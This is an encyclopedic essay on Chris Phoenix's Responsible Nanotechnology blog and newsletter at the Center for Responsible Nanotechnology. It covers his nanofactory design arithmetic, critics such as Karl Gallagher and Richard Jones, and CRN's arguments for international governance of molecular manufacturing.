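# Chris Phoenix's "Responsible Nanotechnology" Blog and Newsletter Essays

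## What the blog and newsletter were, and who read them

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products by directly controlling molecules, so that a computer file would determine an object's structure down to its molecules. In January 2004 Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder started a blog, *Responsible Nanotechnology*, about what would follow if it worked. They also sent out a monthly newsletter with a feature essay. They published both through the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a non-profit organisation they had founded in December 2002. Phoenix mainly argued that factories of this kind could arrive suddenly and multiply quickly, before institutions were ready to govern them.

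### The technology

In ordinary chemistry, molecules react when random motion makes them collide in the right way. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would instead hold a reactive molecule and move it to a chosen spot, where it would bond. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, listed some early laboratory steps toward this. Oyabu, a researcher in Japan, had removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone, but had not yet reported making patterns of many atoms. Liao and Seeman had built a DNA machine that could guide the construction of several different DNA strands, with other strands serving as the program. Phoenix also cited the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that folded molecules can do manufacturing.

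Phoenix described three milestones between building at the scale of molecules and making a finished product. Basic molecular manufacturing is digital control of precise molecular assembly, which he thought researchers had almost achieved by 2005. Exponential molecular manufacturing begins when the systems can build more usable systems, so that capacity grows by doubling. Integrated molecular manufacturing combines the tiny outputs into large products.

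The nanofactory, a self-contained machine that might fit on a desk, would do the combining. One molecular tool could never make a laptop by itself, so Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, described a programmable machine made of many small fabricators working together. Nanotechnology was popularly imagined at the time as a swarm of free-floating robots, and CRN put a good deal of effort into correcting that image. A robot arm outside its factory would do nothing, like a light bulb outside its socket, according to a press release that Rocky Rawstern, editor of the trade newsletter *NanoNews-Now*, reprinted in his February 2005 issue.

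The doubling made the idea alarming as well as attractive. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an essay on a Dartmouth College website, repeats an example from Treder and Phoenix in which a nanofactory takes 24 hours to build another, and each new one starts building at once. The number doubles every day, and after thirty days it reaches 2<sup>30</sup>, about 1.07 billion, which they estimated was enough for every household in the world. The doubling can continue only while there are enough raw materials and energy. CRN included this condition when it said that an owner could build as many nanofactories as resources allowed.

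Most of the research called nanotechnology had little to do with any of this. Governments and companies were mainly paying for nanoscale materials, such as carbon nanotubes and fine particles with useful properties. Phoenix and Treder told Rawstern that the difference was how much information the equipment could carry to the nanoscale. Researchers could make small and useful objects, but their equipment carried very little information, so the products were small, simple or both. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy later made a similar distinction. It counts nanotubes, shapes folded from DNA and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology, but not as "atomically precise manufacturing", because none of them allows programmable manufacturing of large structures.

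The hazards differ too. Nanoparticles may be toxic, and CRN advised treating them like any other unfamiliar chemical. Its own concern was new systems of production, which in 2005 it expected within ten to fifteen years.

The idea came from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave it a technical treatment in *Nanosystems* (1992). Phoenix took Drexler's class at Stanford in 1988 and later wrote a paper with him on how to build nanofactories safely.

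### The Center and its publications

According to the biography that the news site Nanotechnology Now printed with his papers, Phoenix earned a master's degree in computer science at Stanford in 1991, spent six years as an embedded software engineer, and then worked on correcting dyslexia before co-founding CRN and working there full time. Treder's background was in media and communications. Accordingly, Phoenix was director of research and Treder was executive director.

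The launch announcement from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) gave New York as its headquarters and quoted Phoenix describing its role as "primarily educational". CRN was a very small operation. Its founders told the writer Jamais Cascio, in *Revolution in a Box* (2006), that it had no paid positions and that both of them had given up professional careers to run it.

In *Blogging responsibly* (2005), Howard Lovy, a journalist who wrote the blog NanoBot, published CRN's description of its blog as a daily weblog covering its activities, its research findings, and technical and political developments that bore on its work. The blog aimed to get individuals and groups to concentrate on the real risks and benefits of the technology, and eventually to produce plans for managing it worldwide. Phoenix and his colleague usually answered interviews jointly as "CRN", so statements from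 those interviews belong to both men, not to Phoenix alone.

The blog was daily and needed many short pieces. *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2006) is typical. It starts from a question people often asked Treder on his travels, whether there was such a thing as irresponsible nanotechnology, and uses it to restate CRN's definition of the responsible kind. Phoenix also argued with readers in the comments. He once asked Richard Jones, a British physicist, why living things had never evolved to make graphite, given that it is very strong and that chemists had made sheets of more than 200 carbon atoms in solution. Jones replied at such length that he reused the answer as a post on his own blog, Soft Machines, titled *If biology is so smart*.

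The newsletter's feature essays allowed longer arguments. "Who remembers analog computers?", which Rawstern excerpted beside a second CRN interview in March 2006, compared the nanotechnology of the day to analog computing. Analog machines work directly and elegantly with physical quantities. Digital machines are less direct, but they became cheaper, more flexible and easier to design for, and replaced analog ones almost everywhere. Phoenix suggested that molecular manufacturing might do the same by using the precision of atoms and their bonds much as a digital computer uses discrete values. The comparison shows that such a takeover is possible but not that it is likely, and Phoenix left open whether the new methods would replace other nanoscale technologies or only complement them.

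CRN published longer technical papers on its main website. It also wrote briefing documents for others to republish, such as *Nanobots Not Needed* (Treder, 2005), which Treder posted to the sci.nanotech discussion group.

### The roadmap conference of October 2007

The blog came closest to reporting when it covered an October 2007 conference in Arlington, Virginia, that launched the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, the main organisation promoting Drexler's ideas, had begun the roadmap with the research group Battelle to survey existing work and identify routes toward nanoscale systems that could build things with atomic precision. CRN had followed the project with some unease. Its founders told Rawstern that they had set up a policy task force of more than 60 members because they expected the roadmap to speed up technical development while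 preparation for its effects lagged behind.

Phoenix blogged the whole conference live. Damian Allis, a Syracuse University chemist who spoke there, joked that Phoenix had "practically polished the letters off his keyboard". Allis's reply to a request for brief comments on the event grew into a small essay, and Treder offered to make it that month's newsletter feature. In the essay, *Productive Nanosystems*, Allis interpreted the conference but skipped much of what the speakers had said because Phoenix had already recorded it, and sent readers to the blog for the discussions of pathways and applications.

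Allis's interpretation was more reserved than CRN's usual writing. He insisted that the document covered any system that makes atomically precise structures under programmable control, not molecular manufacturing in particular, and that the ribosome was the closest existing example. He explained that a reaction with a 90 per cent yield, or a batch of gold particles all about 100 nanometres wide, is not atomically precise. He called the fully developed productive nanosystem a distant and "occasionally ridiculed" idea, far beyond current understanding in any science. He also allowed that placing atoms mechanically might not be the best way to make many things, though he thought it absurd to predict that nobody would manage it within fifty years. He compared futurists to people planning the perfect paragraph while researchers were still putting the keyboard together. CRN featured this essay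 even though its own forecast was that the technology was ten to fifteen years away, which suggests that the newsletter did more than promote CRN's views.

Phoenix was definitely still posting at full pace in October 2007, but it is uncertain when he slowed down or stopped. A printout of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) home page from 6 November 2007 still offers subscriptions to the monthly newsletter. According to *Opening Remarks* (2010), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Treder served as CRN's executive director for six years, which puts his departure around the end of 2008. He later became IEET's managing director, and CRN lost one of the two people who had kept it going.

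The blog's host, TypePad, has since closed too. TechRadar's *Long beloved Typepad blogging platform is shutting down for good* (2025) reported that the service would end on 30 September 2025 and that users' content would become unavailable. Terrett, who had blogged there for two decades, later wrote in *20-year archive 2005* that the company had shut down all the blogs. As the technology site NoypiGeeks pointed out, posts survive only where a web archive such as the Wayback Machine had already saved them or somebody had reprinted them. For instance, IEET reprinted Treder's post on irresponsible nanotechnology, and Jones quoted Phoenix in a reply to him. A Wayback copy from 2020 preserves Phoenix's 2005 paper, which was on CRN's own site, not the blog.

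### Readers

CRN had admirers before it started its blog. Nanotechnology Now put it on its *Best Of The Best* list for 2003, and Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* profiled the founders in May 2003. By March 2005, Lovy, a fellow blogger, was introducing them to his readers as two people whose impact far outweighed their numbers. His praise was generous, and he gave no figures for visitors or subscribers.

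Jones is a more reliable source, because he disagreed with the blog's owners. In a 2006 round-up of nanotechnology blogs, part of Soft Machines' *A brief update*, Jones, a physicist whom the Royal Society had just elected a fellow, credited *Responsible Nanotechnology* with "the most impressive output in terms of sheer volume" and called it the market leader at the "faith-based end" of the field. He also complained that its owners would not debate informed critics such as himself, and predicted that this would marginalize them. Yet he followed the blog and replied to Phoenix's technical arguments in detail more than once. In Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, he answered rebuttals of one of his posts from both Phoenix and Christine Peterson, who wrote for Foresight's blog Nanodot.

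Foresight passed CRN's work along to its own readers, sometimes doing little more than relaying announcements. Bradbury's *Moving closer to "real" molecular manufacturing* reproduced Treder's own text about a new study by Phoenix, and the Foresight Institute's *Eleven new nanotech essays from CRN* listed essays from the policy task force. Brian Wang, the writer of the technology blog Next Big Future, had an article in the same March 2006 issue of *NanoNews-Now* as the founders' interview. This places him in the same small community but does not show that he was a regular reader.

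The widest exposure probably came in February 2006, when the environmental site WorldChanging published Cascio's interview. This was hardly an outside endorsement, since Cascio belonged to CRN's task force, as he disclosed, and Ray Kurzweil, another member, ran the site that reprinted the piece the following month. The day after WorldChanging published the interview, a user of Slashdot, a large discussion site for programmers, posted a link to it. The thread, *Responsible Nanotechnology Interview* (2006), drew 65 comments. The audience was large for a day, but it had come for the interview on WorldChanging rather than for the blog. One commenter supplied the blog's address. Another remembered writing to thank Phoenix for putting detailed papers where anyone could read them without a subscription, and being surprised to get a reply. A chemist objected that engineers and computer scientists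 apply their intuitions about large machines to a scale where atoms are always moving. Someone else asked what professional credentials the founders had. Commenters also spent a good part of the thread discussing Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* and joking about the founders' beards.

There is much less evidence that any of this reading changed what people did. The closest example is the Dartmouth essay, a student-level survey of the subject. It repeats CRN's doubling example and, like CRN, concludes from it that ethical study should begin before the technology exists.

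Officials did hear from CRN. The founders presented to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in February 2005 CRN presented an early version of *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, by request, to a committee organised by the US National Academy of Sciences. The committee was preparing for an investigation of molecular manufacturing that Congress had ordered. The review appeared in 2006 and called for experimental research. CRN would have welcomed that, but Drexler, in a text that Allis reproduced in *Single-Atom Manipulation And The Chemistry Of Mechanosynthesis Slidecast*, described the review as an assessment of the technical analysis in his own book, *Nanosystems*. The invitation shows that somebody at the Academy knew of CRN and wanted to hear from it, but not whether the paper changed the review.

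## Why Phoenix expected fast production and fast product design

In the paper that CRN presented to the Academy's committee, Phoenix argued briefly that molecular manufacturing should be fast. He had already argued this at much greater length in the roughly 80-page *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. He told Rawstern, in *All About Bootstrapping* (2003), that he wrote the longer paper to show that the technology would be "a really big deal, and could happen quite suddenly". Many people thought that even after the chemistry worked, engineers would need decades to learn to build useful products with it.

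Phoenix assumed the chemistry would work. He started with a working fabricator, a machine about 200 nanometres across that can build objects of its own size and complexity from dissolved molecules, and worked out how to get from one fabricator to a factory that fits on a table. He said in Treder's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* that everything except the fabricator was within reach of the engineering of the day. This was a large exception because, as Lewis (2009) pointed out, the proposal doesn't explain how anyone would build the first fabricator.

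### Speed from small size

Building things one atom at a time sounds hopelessly slow, and with laboratory equipment it would be. Phoenix took as his example a scanning probe microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms with a sharp tip. It weighs 2 kg, measures about 10 cm and places ten carbon atoms a second. A carbon atom has a mass of about 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup> kg, so the microscope would have to place 10<sup>26</sup> atoms to make its own mass of product. That would take 10<sup>25</sup> seconds, or about 300 million billion years. (Phoenix printed 10<sup>26</sup> seconds, apparently forgetting to divide by ten atoms a second.)

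He used the term "relative productivity" for how quickly a tool can make its own mass of product. It depends on the tool's mass, how often the tool operates and how much material it adds each time. A tool one tenth as wide has about a thousandth of the mass, because mass falls with the cube of size. It also works about ten times as fast. Freitas and Merkle (2004) give the reason in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*: at a given velocity, smaller parts have less distance to travel. If the tool still adds one atom at a time, the two effects multiply to 10,000. In general, for a tool of size *L*:

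relative productivity ∝ (operations per second) ÷ (mass of tool) ∝ *L*<sup>−1</sup> ÷ *L*<sup>3</sup> = *L*<sup>−4</sup>

Shrinking the microscope a million times, from 10 cm to 100 nanometres, reduces its mass to 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kg, the mass of 100 million carbon atoms, and raises its speed to 10 million atoms a second. It can then make its own mass in ten seconds. Phoenix wrote 100 seconds because he carried his earlier error forward, but the argument works with either number. He thought that even 1,000 or 10,000 seconds would make the technology very worthwhile, and noted that an inkjet printer takes about 10,000 seconds to print its own weight in ink.

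Ten million operations a second would require the tip to move at only 2 metres a second, because the distances are so short. But that operation rate is about ten times that of the fastest known enzymes. The scaling argument covers only the motion, so it doesn't show that a reaction will succeed every time at that pace.

Phoenix assumed a much slower rate in the nanofactory design. He started from a fabricator that Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, had proposed in 1999, and allowed it three hours to make a block of about 1.4 billion atoms. That is about 130,000 atoms a second, nearly 80 times slower than the shrunken microscope. Merkle had told him that 15 minutes might be possible with care. Phoenix called his three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody had designed a fabricator in detail.

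### What doubling adds

A tool this small makes very little, even if it is highly productive for its size. Phoenix calculated that a single fabricator placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to make one gram.

In his plan, the first fabricator builds a machine with twice its capacity, which builds another with twice the capacity again. After 57 doublings there are about 1.44 × 10<sup>17</sup> working fabricators. Each makes one block 200 nanometres wide. Small robotic cranes then press eight blocks together into a block twice as wide, and larger cranes do the same with those blocks. After 19 rounds, they have made a cube 10.5 cm across that weighs up to 4 kg.

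Phoenix estimated how long the doublings would take by counting product cycles, the three-hour periods in which every fabricator makes one block. Each of the early doublings needs two cycles. Later ones need at least five, because the bigger machines also contain computers, walls and spare parts. The total is 250 to 300 cycles, or a little under 40 days, if every design works the first time. Since not every design would, he told Rawstern to expect about three months between the first fabricator and the first nanofactory. He expected the fabricator itself to take four or five years of well-funded work, and thought someone would have built one before 2015, but nobody did.

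The finished factory would be about a metre wide and weigh 10 kg or less. In his introduction, Phoenix estimates that it could copy itself in fifteen hours. His detailed calculation gives three or four cycles, and Freitas and Merkle summarised the design as needing as little as twelve hours. All of these are shorter than the 24 hours in CRN's example of a factory that doubles every day for a month.

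But that example would require more electricity than the world can generate. By Phoenix's figures, making an 8 kg factory takes about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply enough for about 12,000 factories a day. On the last day of CRN's month, the existing factories would have to build more than 500 million new ones, which would take about 45,000 such power stations, several times the world's generating capacity. The early doublings might be as fast as Phoenix said, but the last ones could not be unless the factories had first built a new power supply.

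### Errors and spare parts

With more than 10<sup>17</sup> fabricators in a factory, some are bound to break. Phoenix was mainly concerned with background radiation, which can knock atoms out of place. Using an estimate by Drexler, he calculated that one block full of delicate machinery has a 98 per cent chance of lasting a century, but that a machine with 16,000 such blocks and no spares has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of a disabling hit each day.

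His solution was to add spares at several levels. Nine fabricators do the work of eight, nine of these groups do the work of eight groups, and so on. Suppose that each device has a 1 per cent chance of failing in some period. Eight devices without a spare would fail as a group 7.7 per cent of the time, since any one failure is enough. With a spare, the group fails only if at least two of the nine devices fail. If *q* is the chance that one device fails, the chance that the group fails is

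1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>9</sup> − 9*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>8</sup>

The first term subtracted is the chance that no device fails, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. For *q* = 1 per cent, the group has a 0.34 per cent chance of failing, about a third of the chance for one device. At the next level each group counts as a device, and the same formula gives a failure chance of 0.04 per cent.

| Chance that one device fails | Eight devices plus a spare | Eight groups plus a spare group |
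|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34% | 0.04% |
| 3% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 13% |

The scheme keeps failures from accumulating across levels only if each device's chance of failure, *q*, is below about 3.2 per cent. There are 36 possible pairs among nine devices, so for small *q* the chance of a double failure is roughly 36*q*<sup>2</sup>. When *q* is very small, this is less than *q*, so a group with a spare is more reliable than a single device. At about 3.2 per cent, the two are equally reliable. Above that, a group with a spare is still more reliable than one without, but each added level makes failure more likely.

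If Drexler's estimate was right, a fabricator would have about a 0.024 per cent chance of radiation damage in a year, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Three levels of spares would have been enough, but Phoenix used four so that the factory could tolerate ten times as much damage. The spares add about 60 per cent to the mass of the fabricators.

This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. But one particle might destroy several neighbouring fabricators, and a single spare could not replace them all. Phoenix thought this made the calculation suspect for a design with five spares beside every eight fabricators at the lowest level and none higher up. He assumed that moderate shielding would leave only widely scattered damage, and said that otherwise the spares would have to be further apart.

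Distance does not help with a fault that all the copies share, such as a design mistake or contaminated raw material. If contamination stops a whole group one time in a hundred, better fabricators cannot bring the group's failure rate below 1 per cent.

Phoenix had been discussing errors since at least 1991, when he posted on sci.nanotech about a nanomachine for preventing mutation. Schneider (1991), in *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, replied that encoding was better than checking against several copies. An error-correcting code stores a few extra digits that a machine can use to recover damaged ones. In the 2003 design, Phoenix used codes for computer memory, with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. He relied on spares for the fabricators, because a code cannot repair a broken one.

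Later work on other small systems partly supports both redundancy and its critics. Schulman, Wright and Winfree (2015), in *Increasing Redundancy Exponentially Reduces Error Rates during Algorithmic Self-Assembly*, reported large gains from redundancy in self-assembling molecules. For electronic circuits, UCLA Samueli's *Study: Error Prevention, Rather than Correction, Best for Future of Nanoelectronic Devices* describes research by the engineer Vwani Roychowdhury that favours keeping parts large enough to avoid errors. Phoenix could have followed that advice only partly, because a tool twice as wide has a sixteenth of the relative productivity. Going from his ideal ten seconds to his acceptable 10,000 seconds would allow a tool between five and six times as wide.

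### Designing products from standard blocks

A fast factory is little use if each product takes years to design. A 10.5 cm cube contains 144 quadrillion blocks, and no designer could specify them one by one. Phoenix expected designers to work as programmers do, by reusing a library of tested components. One block might be solid diamond, another full of electric motors and another full of mechanical logic. A designer would choose a few, arrange them in a pattern and fill a region of the product with it. Someone designing a network of a billion computers would design a single computer and copy it.

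The size of the design file would depend on how complicated the product is, and hardly at all on how big it is. Phoenix thought a few hundred patterns would describe nearly all of the nanofactory, in a file of perhaps 100 gigabytes. Only specialists would work with individual atoms. Each new kind of moving part would need extensive simulation, which he expected to keep the number of different parts small.

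Phoenix also expected quick prototypes to save design time, and he used computer chips as a comparison. A custom chip can take months to manufacture, and a single mistake may make it useless, so its designers often spend months on simulation first. A programmable chip can be changed in seconds, so its designers may skip formal simulation and just try things. He argued that if a nanofactory could produce a prototype within a day, designing its products would be more like working with a programmable chip.

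This was his answer to Ted Kaehler, who had argued in 1996 that the need to test each new product would prevent any sudden change. It is a good answer for products that someone can test by switching them on, but a much weaker one for a medical implant or an aircraft part, where the slow part of testing is waiting to see what happens to patients or to the material over years of use. Phoenix admitted that products as complicated as modern software would probably have as many bugs, and that finding a fault deep inside a solid product might be hard.

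### Control without a computer in every tool

Drexler's original 1986 design gave each assembler its own computer. Phoenix told Rawstern that a fabricator did not need one, because a single computer could run several thousand fabricators.

Phoenix estimated that a machine needs about 25 instructions of 16 bits each to place one atom. A cubic nanometre of diamond contains about 176 atoms, so it would take about 4,400 instructions, and a whole block could take 70 gigabytes if nothing in it repeated. But diamond's structure is very repetitive, so the machine can work from much less data. To add hydrogen atoms to a flat surface, for example, it needs one list of motions for attaching an atom, a table of positions within the crystal pattern and a starting point. Simple circuits can combine these into instructions for thousands of atoms.

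A central computer would therefore work out the motions in advance and broadcast them to the whole factory. Each production module, a unit with 8,192 working fabricators, would have a small computer that picked out the instructions for the blocks the module was making and passed them on to the fabricators. All the fabricators making the same kind of block would move in lockstep. They would not calculate anything or check whether an atom had stuck.

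This makes the factory simple but leaves very little room for chemical mistakes. If an atom fails to bond, the instructions continue anyway, and the next atoms go onto a faulty surface. Phoenix cited preliminary arguments that error rates between one in 10<sup>9</sup> and one in 10<sup>15</sup> operations might be achievable. A block contains 1.4 billion atoms. If each atom takes one operation and any error ruins the block, about three blocks in four would be faulty at the higher error rate, far too many for one spare in nine to fix. At the lower rate, only about one block in 700,000 would be faulty. To stay below the 3.2 per cent threshold for even one batch, the fabricators would need an error rate below one in about 43 billion operations.

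Some errors inside solid diamond would be harmless, so the real requirement may be looser. Phoenix also noted that a machine without sensors can still routinely repeat an unreliable step several times. But the method relies on treating matter as digital, which physicists disputed.

### Gallagher's objection

The most detailed surviving criticism of the design's speed came from Karl Gallagher, who blogged as selenite0. He thought the basic design could be made to work, but argued that it would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not copy itself nearly as fast as Phoenix claimed.

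Phoenix replied in the comments on 14 September 2004. He agreed that he had covered some issues only at a very high level, but thought Gallagher had often picked a difficult option and then treated it as a limit on the design. For instance, Gallagher had worried about making electromagnets from carbon. Phoenix answered that the factory would use electrostatic motors, which are far more powerful for their size when very small. He also said the factory would draw about 200 kilowatts and would not run from an ordinary wall socket. Its coolant would circulate through "a rather large cooling plant", whose mass he had not calculated.

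Gallagher thought this made his case stronger. He had been looking for the minimum equipment needed, with power from the existing grid. A new factory would be useless without both a dedicated 200-kilowatt supply and a plant that could keep it ice cold in any weather, and these would be much heavier and more complicated than he had imagined. He said that copying the nanofactory itself would probably be a small part of the total time.

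He was right that Phoenix's copying time left out an important constraint, the power supply. Generating 200 kilowatts would take about 2,000 square metres of solar collectors, based on Phoenix's own figures for desert sunlight and conversion efficiency. Phoenix had suggested that a factory could run at home if it worked more slowly, but a 2-kilowatt household supply would need about six weeks to deliver the energy for one copy.

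How much this slows copying depends on whether the factory can make its own support equipment. Suppose the collectors and cooling plant weigh 100 kg and the factory can build all of it. At 4 kg every three hours, that adds about three days to each copy. Thirty doublings would then take about three and a half months instead of the two weeks needed with twelve-hour copies, which is still extremely fast by industrial standards. If the factory cannot make the pumps or some other essential part, the number of factories can grow only as fast as ordinary manufacturers supply that part. Phoenix mentioned solar collectors and a possible cooling method, but he did not design either in enough detail to settle whether the factory could make them.

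Gallagher also calculated that moving blocks through the factory would take 23 minutes, not the few seconds Phoenix had given, but this would lengthen a three-hour cycle by only about an eighth. His doubts about reliability are more serious. He said that contaminants, leaks and fragments of broken products would get into the machinery, and that simulations cannot reveal "unknown unknowns" in a technology nobody has built. Phoenix's 40-day estimate depended on designs working the first time, and his three-month estimate left little time to find out why if they didn't.

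Gallagher expected the first self-copying factory to prove that one could exist, but to be slower than dedicated factories and worse at making most products. Some enthusiasts for the technology agreed. Foresight Institute's *the first nanofactories* predicted that early nanofactories would be expensive, "cranky", and very unlikely to copy themselves before they broke down. It said that owning one would be like owning ENIAC, the room-sized early computer, in 1946. The writer was not hostile to Phoenix's work, since a follow-up, Foresight Institute's *limited expensive nanofactories*, lists his paper among the places where the word "nanofactory" first appeared or became well known.

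Phoenix replied to Gallagher that the last small step matters most. A system that makes 99 per cent of its own parts still needs people and outside factories for the rest. Once it makes all of them automatically, he argued, the cost of each feature in a product would fall at least a thousandfold. He gave no calculation for that figure in the exchange, and Gallagher answered that reaching full automation would take time. But Phoenix thought his argument did not depend on his fastest timetable, because even a year would be too short for governments to make policy.

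## Why policy would lag, and how nanofactories might be governed

In the summer of 2003, Phoenix told readers of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter that governments should start planning for molecular manufacturing, even though it might be thirty years away. His essay, *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning*, contains the argument that CRN went on making for years:

1. Once somebody commits to developing the technology, development could be quick.
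2. Manufacturing capacity would then double quickly.
3. New products, including weapons, would follow quickly.
4. Laws and treaties take years.
5. So planning has to begin before the technology exists.

The second premise depends on Phoenix's nanofactory design, and the limits on power and cooling that Gallagher raised apply to it. The other premises need separate support.

### Testing the premises

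In 2003 Phoenix thought a successful programme might take several years and billions of dollars, but he expected the price to fall to perhaps $100 million within a decade as imaging, chemistry and computer simulation improved. He later told the New Haven Independent (*Nanofactories*) that a well-funded effort could produce a general-purpose nanofactory within five years. But his time estimates did not get shorter as the tools improved. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) gives his estimate for a secret government project as at least ten years.

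The premise is conditional, so the lack of a nanofactory doesn't refute it, but nobody has tested it either. Phoenix told GiveWell that the world was spending only about $1 million a year on the technology, unless there was a secret project. Ten years is long enough to make some policy if governments know they need to. Phoenix thought they might not, because a secret project could hire competent chemists and physicists who were not famous, and nobody would notice that they had stopped publishing.

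Phoenix worried most about weapons. If countries can develop new ones very quickly, each has less chance to monitor its rivals and less idea of what it will face next. He asked readers to imagine a million unmanned aircraft that could navigate and recognise patterns by themselves. A country with a temporary lead would be tempted to attack before losing it. He expected either domination by one power or a series of increasingly destructive wars. In 2014 he added that the nuclear balance of terror was a poor guide, because the available attacks and defences would keep changing, and he thought attack would be much easier than defence.

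The Foresight Institute post that compared early nanofactories to ENIAC was a reply to the futurist Michael Anissimov, not to CRN, but it bears on this premise. Its writer expected a long series of generations, each somewhat faster and more capable. The major powers would probably advance fastest, and since they already had nuclear weapons, they would have no reason to "upset the applecart". This is a good answer to the fear that somebody will conquer the world with the first nanofactory, but a weaker one to Phoenix, who worried that the major powers would frighten each other. Still, if each generation took years, rivals would have time to see a lead developing and negotiate. Phoenix was also less gloomy by 2014, and pointed out that people had not pursued many dangerous uses of biotechnology.

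As for the fourth premise, Phoenix thought that setting up an international administration might take more than a decade. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder said it might take as long as twenty years. Neither explained his figure, but the history of nuclear weapons makes both believable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States did, but the International Atomic Energy Agency was not founded until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970.

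Domestic regulation can be just as slow. Davies and Rejeski call the US Environmental Protection Agency a "bureaucratic tortoise" that has spent its existence dealing with older inventions such as the internal combustion engine. Rejeski's *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* gives an estimate of 34 to 53 years for precautionary testing of ordinary nanomaterials. Governments can pass emergency laws much faster, but CRN answered that rushed controls could be abusive or make matters worse, so the premise is that good laws take years.

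It is harder to say whether anyone can plan usefully so early. The investor Josh Wolfe asked how anyone could intelligently regulate something still in "the discovery and development stage". He wanted governments to "leave nanotech development alone" and let agencies judge particular products before they went on sale. Treder (2005), in *Green trouble brewing on the horizon for nanotech*, agreed that it was too early for one set of rules covering all nanotechnologies, but did not think it was too early for public debate. He also noted that Wolfe seemed to be writing only about nanomaterials, so the two men barely disagreed about molecular manufacturing.

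Wolfe's question is still fair to ask of CRN. Much of its planning consisted of more research, and it outlined thirty studies it considered essential. Treder wrote in IEET's *Does 10% = Halfway?* that these might get the world halfway to where it needed to be. But CRN's most detailed rules were for one machine, the self-contained nanofactory. If the technology arrived as a laboratory process that only specialists could run, many of those rules would not apply.

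### Was it inevitable?

Phoenix wrote that development "appears inevitable" for two reasons. Armed forces would want the technology even if public pressure kept it out of consumer goods. The technology was also getting easier to develop each year, so eventually many laboratories would be able to do it.

Scholars of technology distrust claims that a technology is inevitable. Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, examined such claims in nanotechnology generally. His main example was Drexler, who had presented each step toward molecular machines as leading naturally to the next. Mody argued that repeating such predictions makes them more plausible, because it helps advocates recruit people and institutions. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, pointed out that enthusiasts contradict themselves. They say nanotechnology is coming anyway when somebody proposes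 regulation, but say it may not come without help when they want research money or favourable laws. Sparrow was also writing about the whole field. He quoted CRN once, for its claim that the technology would be revolutionary, not that it was inevitable.

The criticism still partly applies to Phoenix. He suggested that the safest course might be a single international development programme, combined with some way to stop countries developing the technology independently. If countries could agree to that, they could presumably agree not to develop it at all. Phoenix answered that a country with access to the products has less reason to cheat than one that gets nothing. That is a sensible reason to choose a shared programme over a ban, but it implies that countries do have a choice.

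### From open research to international administration

Phoenix had not always wanted this much control. In October 2002, two months before he and Treder founded CRN, he argued in *Science, Nanotechnology, and Responsibility* (Phoenix, 2002) against any limits on research. He said nobody can tell from a basic discovery what harm will come of it. Scientists discovered X-rays and radioactivity within a year of each other. X-rays sounded more like a science-fiction death ray, but they became a medical tool, while radioactivity led to the atomic bomb.

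If one country stopped development, others would carry on. Phoenix thought the United States had left itself less prepared for biological weapons by cancelling its own programme while the Soviet Union kept one. Governments could try to regulate products instead, but he doubted this would work well for anything as portable and desirable as recreational drugs.

He then turned to who should do the regulating. *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (Phoenix, 2002) started from Jane Jacobs's book *Systems of Survival*, which describes two codes of conduct, Guardian and Commercial. Phoenix added a third for things that people can copy almost for free. By "ethics" he meant the rules an organisation expects its members to follow, not their private morals.

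| System | Situations it suits | Typical rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | One side's gain is the other's loss | Be loyal, shun trading, deceive if the task needs it | Armies, police |
| Commercial | Both sides gain by trading | Be honest, compete, shun force | Companies |
| Information | Copies cost almost nothing and benefit everyone | Publish everything, cooperate, credit the author | Open-source programmers |

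An organisation gets into trouble when it mixes the codes. In an example from Jacobs, a police department tried to become more efficient by paying officers a bonus for each arrest, and the officers made many false arrests.

In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) applied this to nanofactories, which he thought would need all three kinds of organisation. Guardians would be needed to stop people from making weapons, and companies would pay for much of the development. Volunteers could relieve a great deal of poverty by giving away designs, as Linux programmers give away software, because a nanofactory could make the products for little more than the cost of raw materials. He suggested treating the nanofactory as shared infrastructure, like the Internet. Guardians would regulate it, companies would charge for some uses, and volunteers would improve it and add free products.

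The Guardians in this scheme are alarming. Phoenix wanted a nanotechnology police with "broad powers to exert force on random people or property", and said it was crucial that they be incorruptible. He relied mainly on Jacobs's rules, such as the ban on trading, to keep them that way. He also admitted that most organisations don't recognise the limits of their own code, and that the government, which normally restrains the others, has the same problem. Societies had corrected such mistakes slowly in the past, and he thought nanotechnology would develop too fast for that.

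By 2003 Phoenix was willing to see research controlled too. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, published in January and revised in December, Phoenix and Treder (2003) wrote that research leading to the technology would probably need careful monitoring and control, and that only product design could be left fairly free. The essay for the Federation of American Scientists then proposed the single international programme. In October, after Treder had presented the three systems at a conference in Darmstadt, CRN publicly called for an international administration, arguing that no existing body could manage the benefits and risks.

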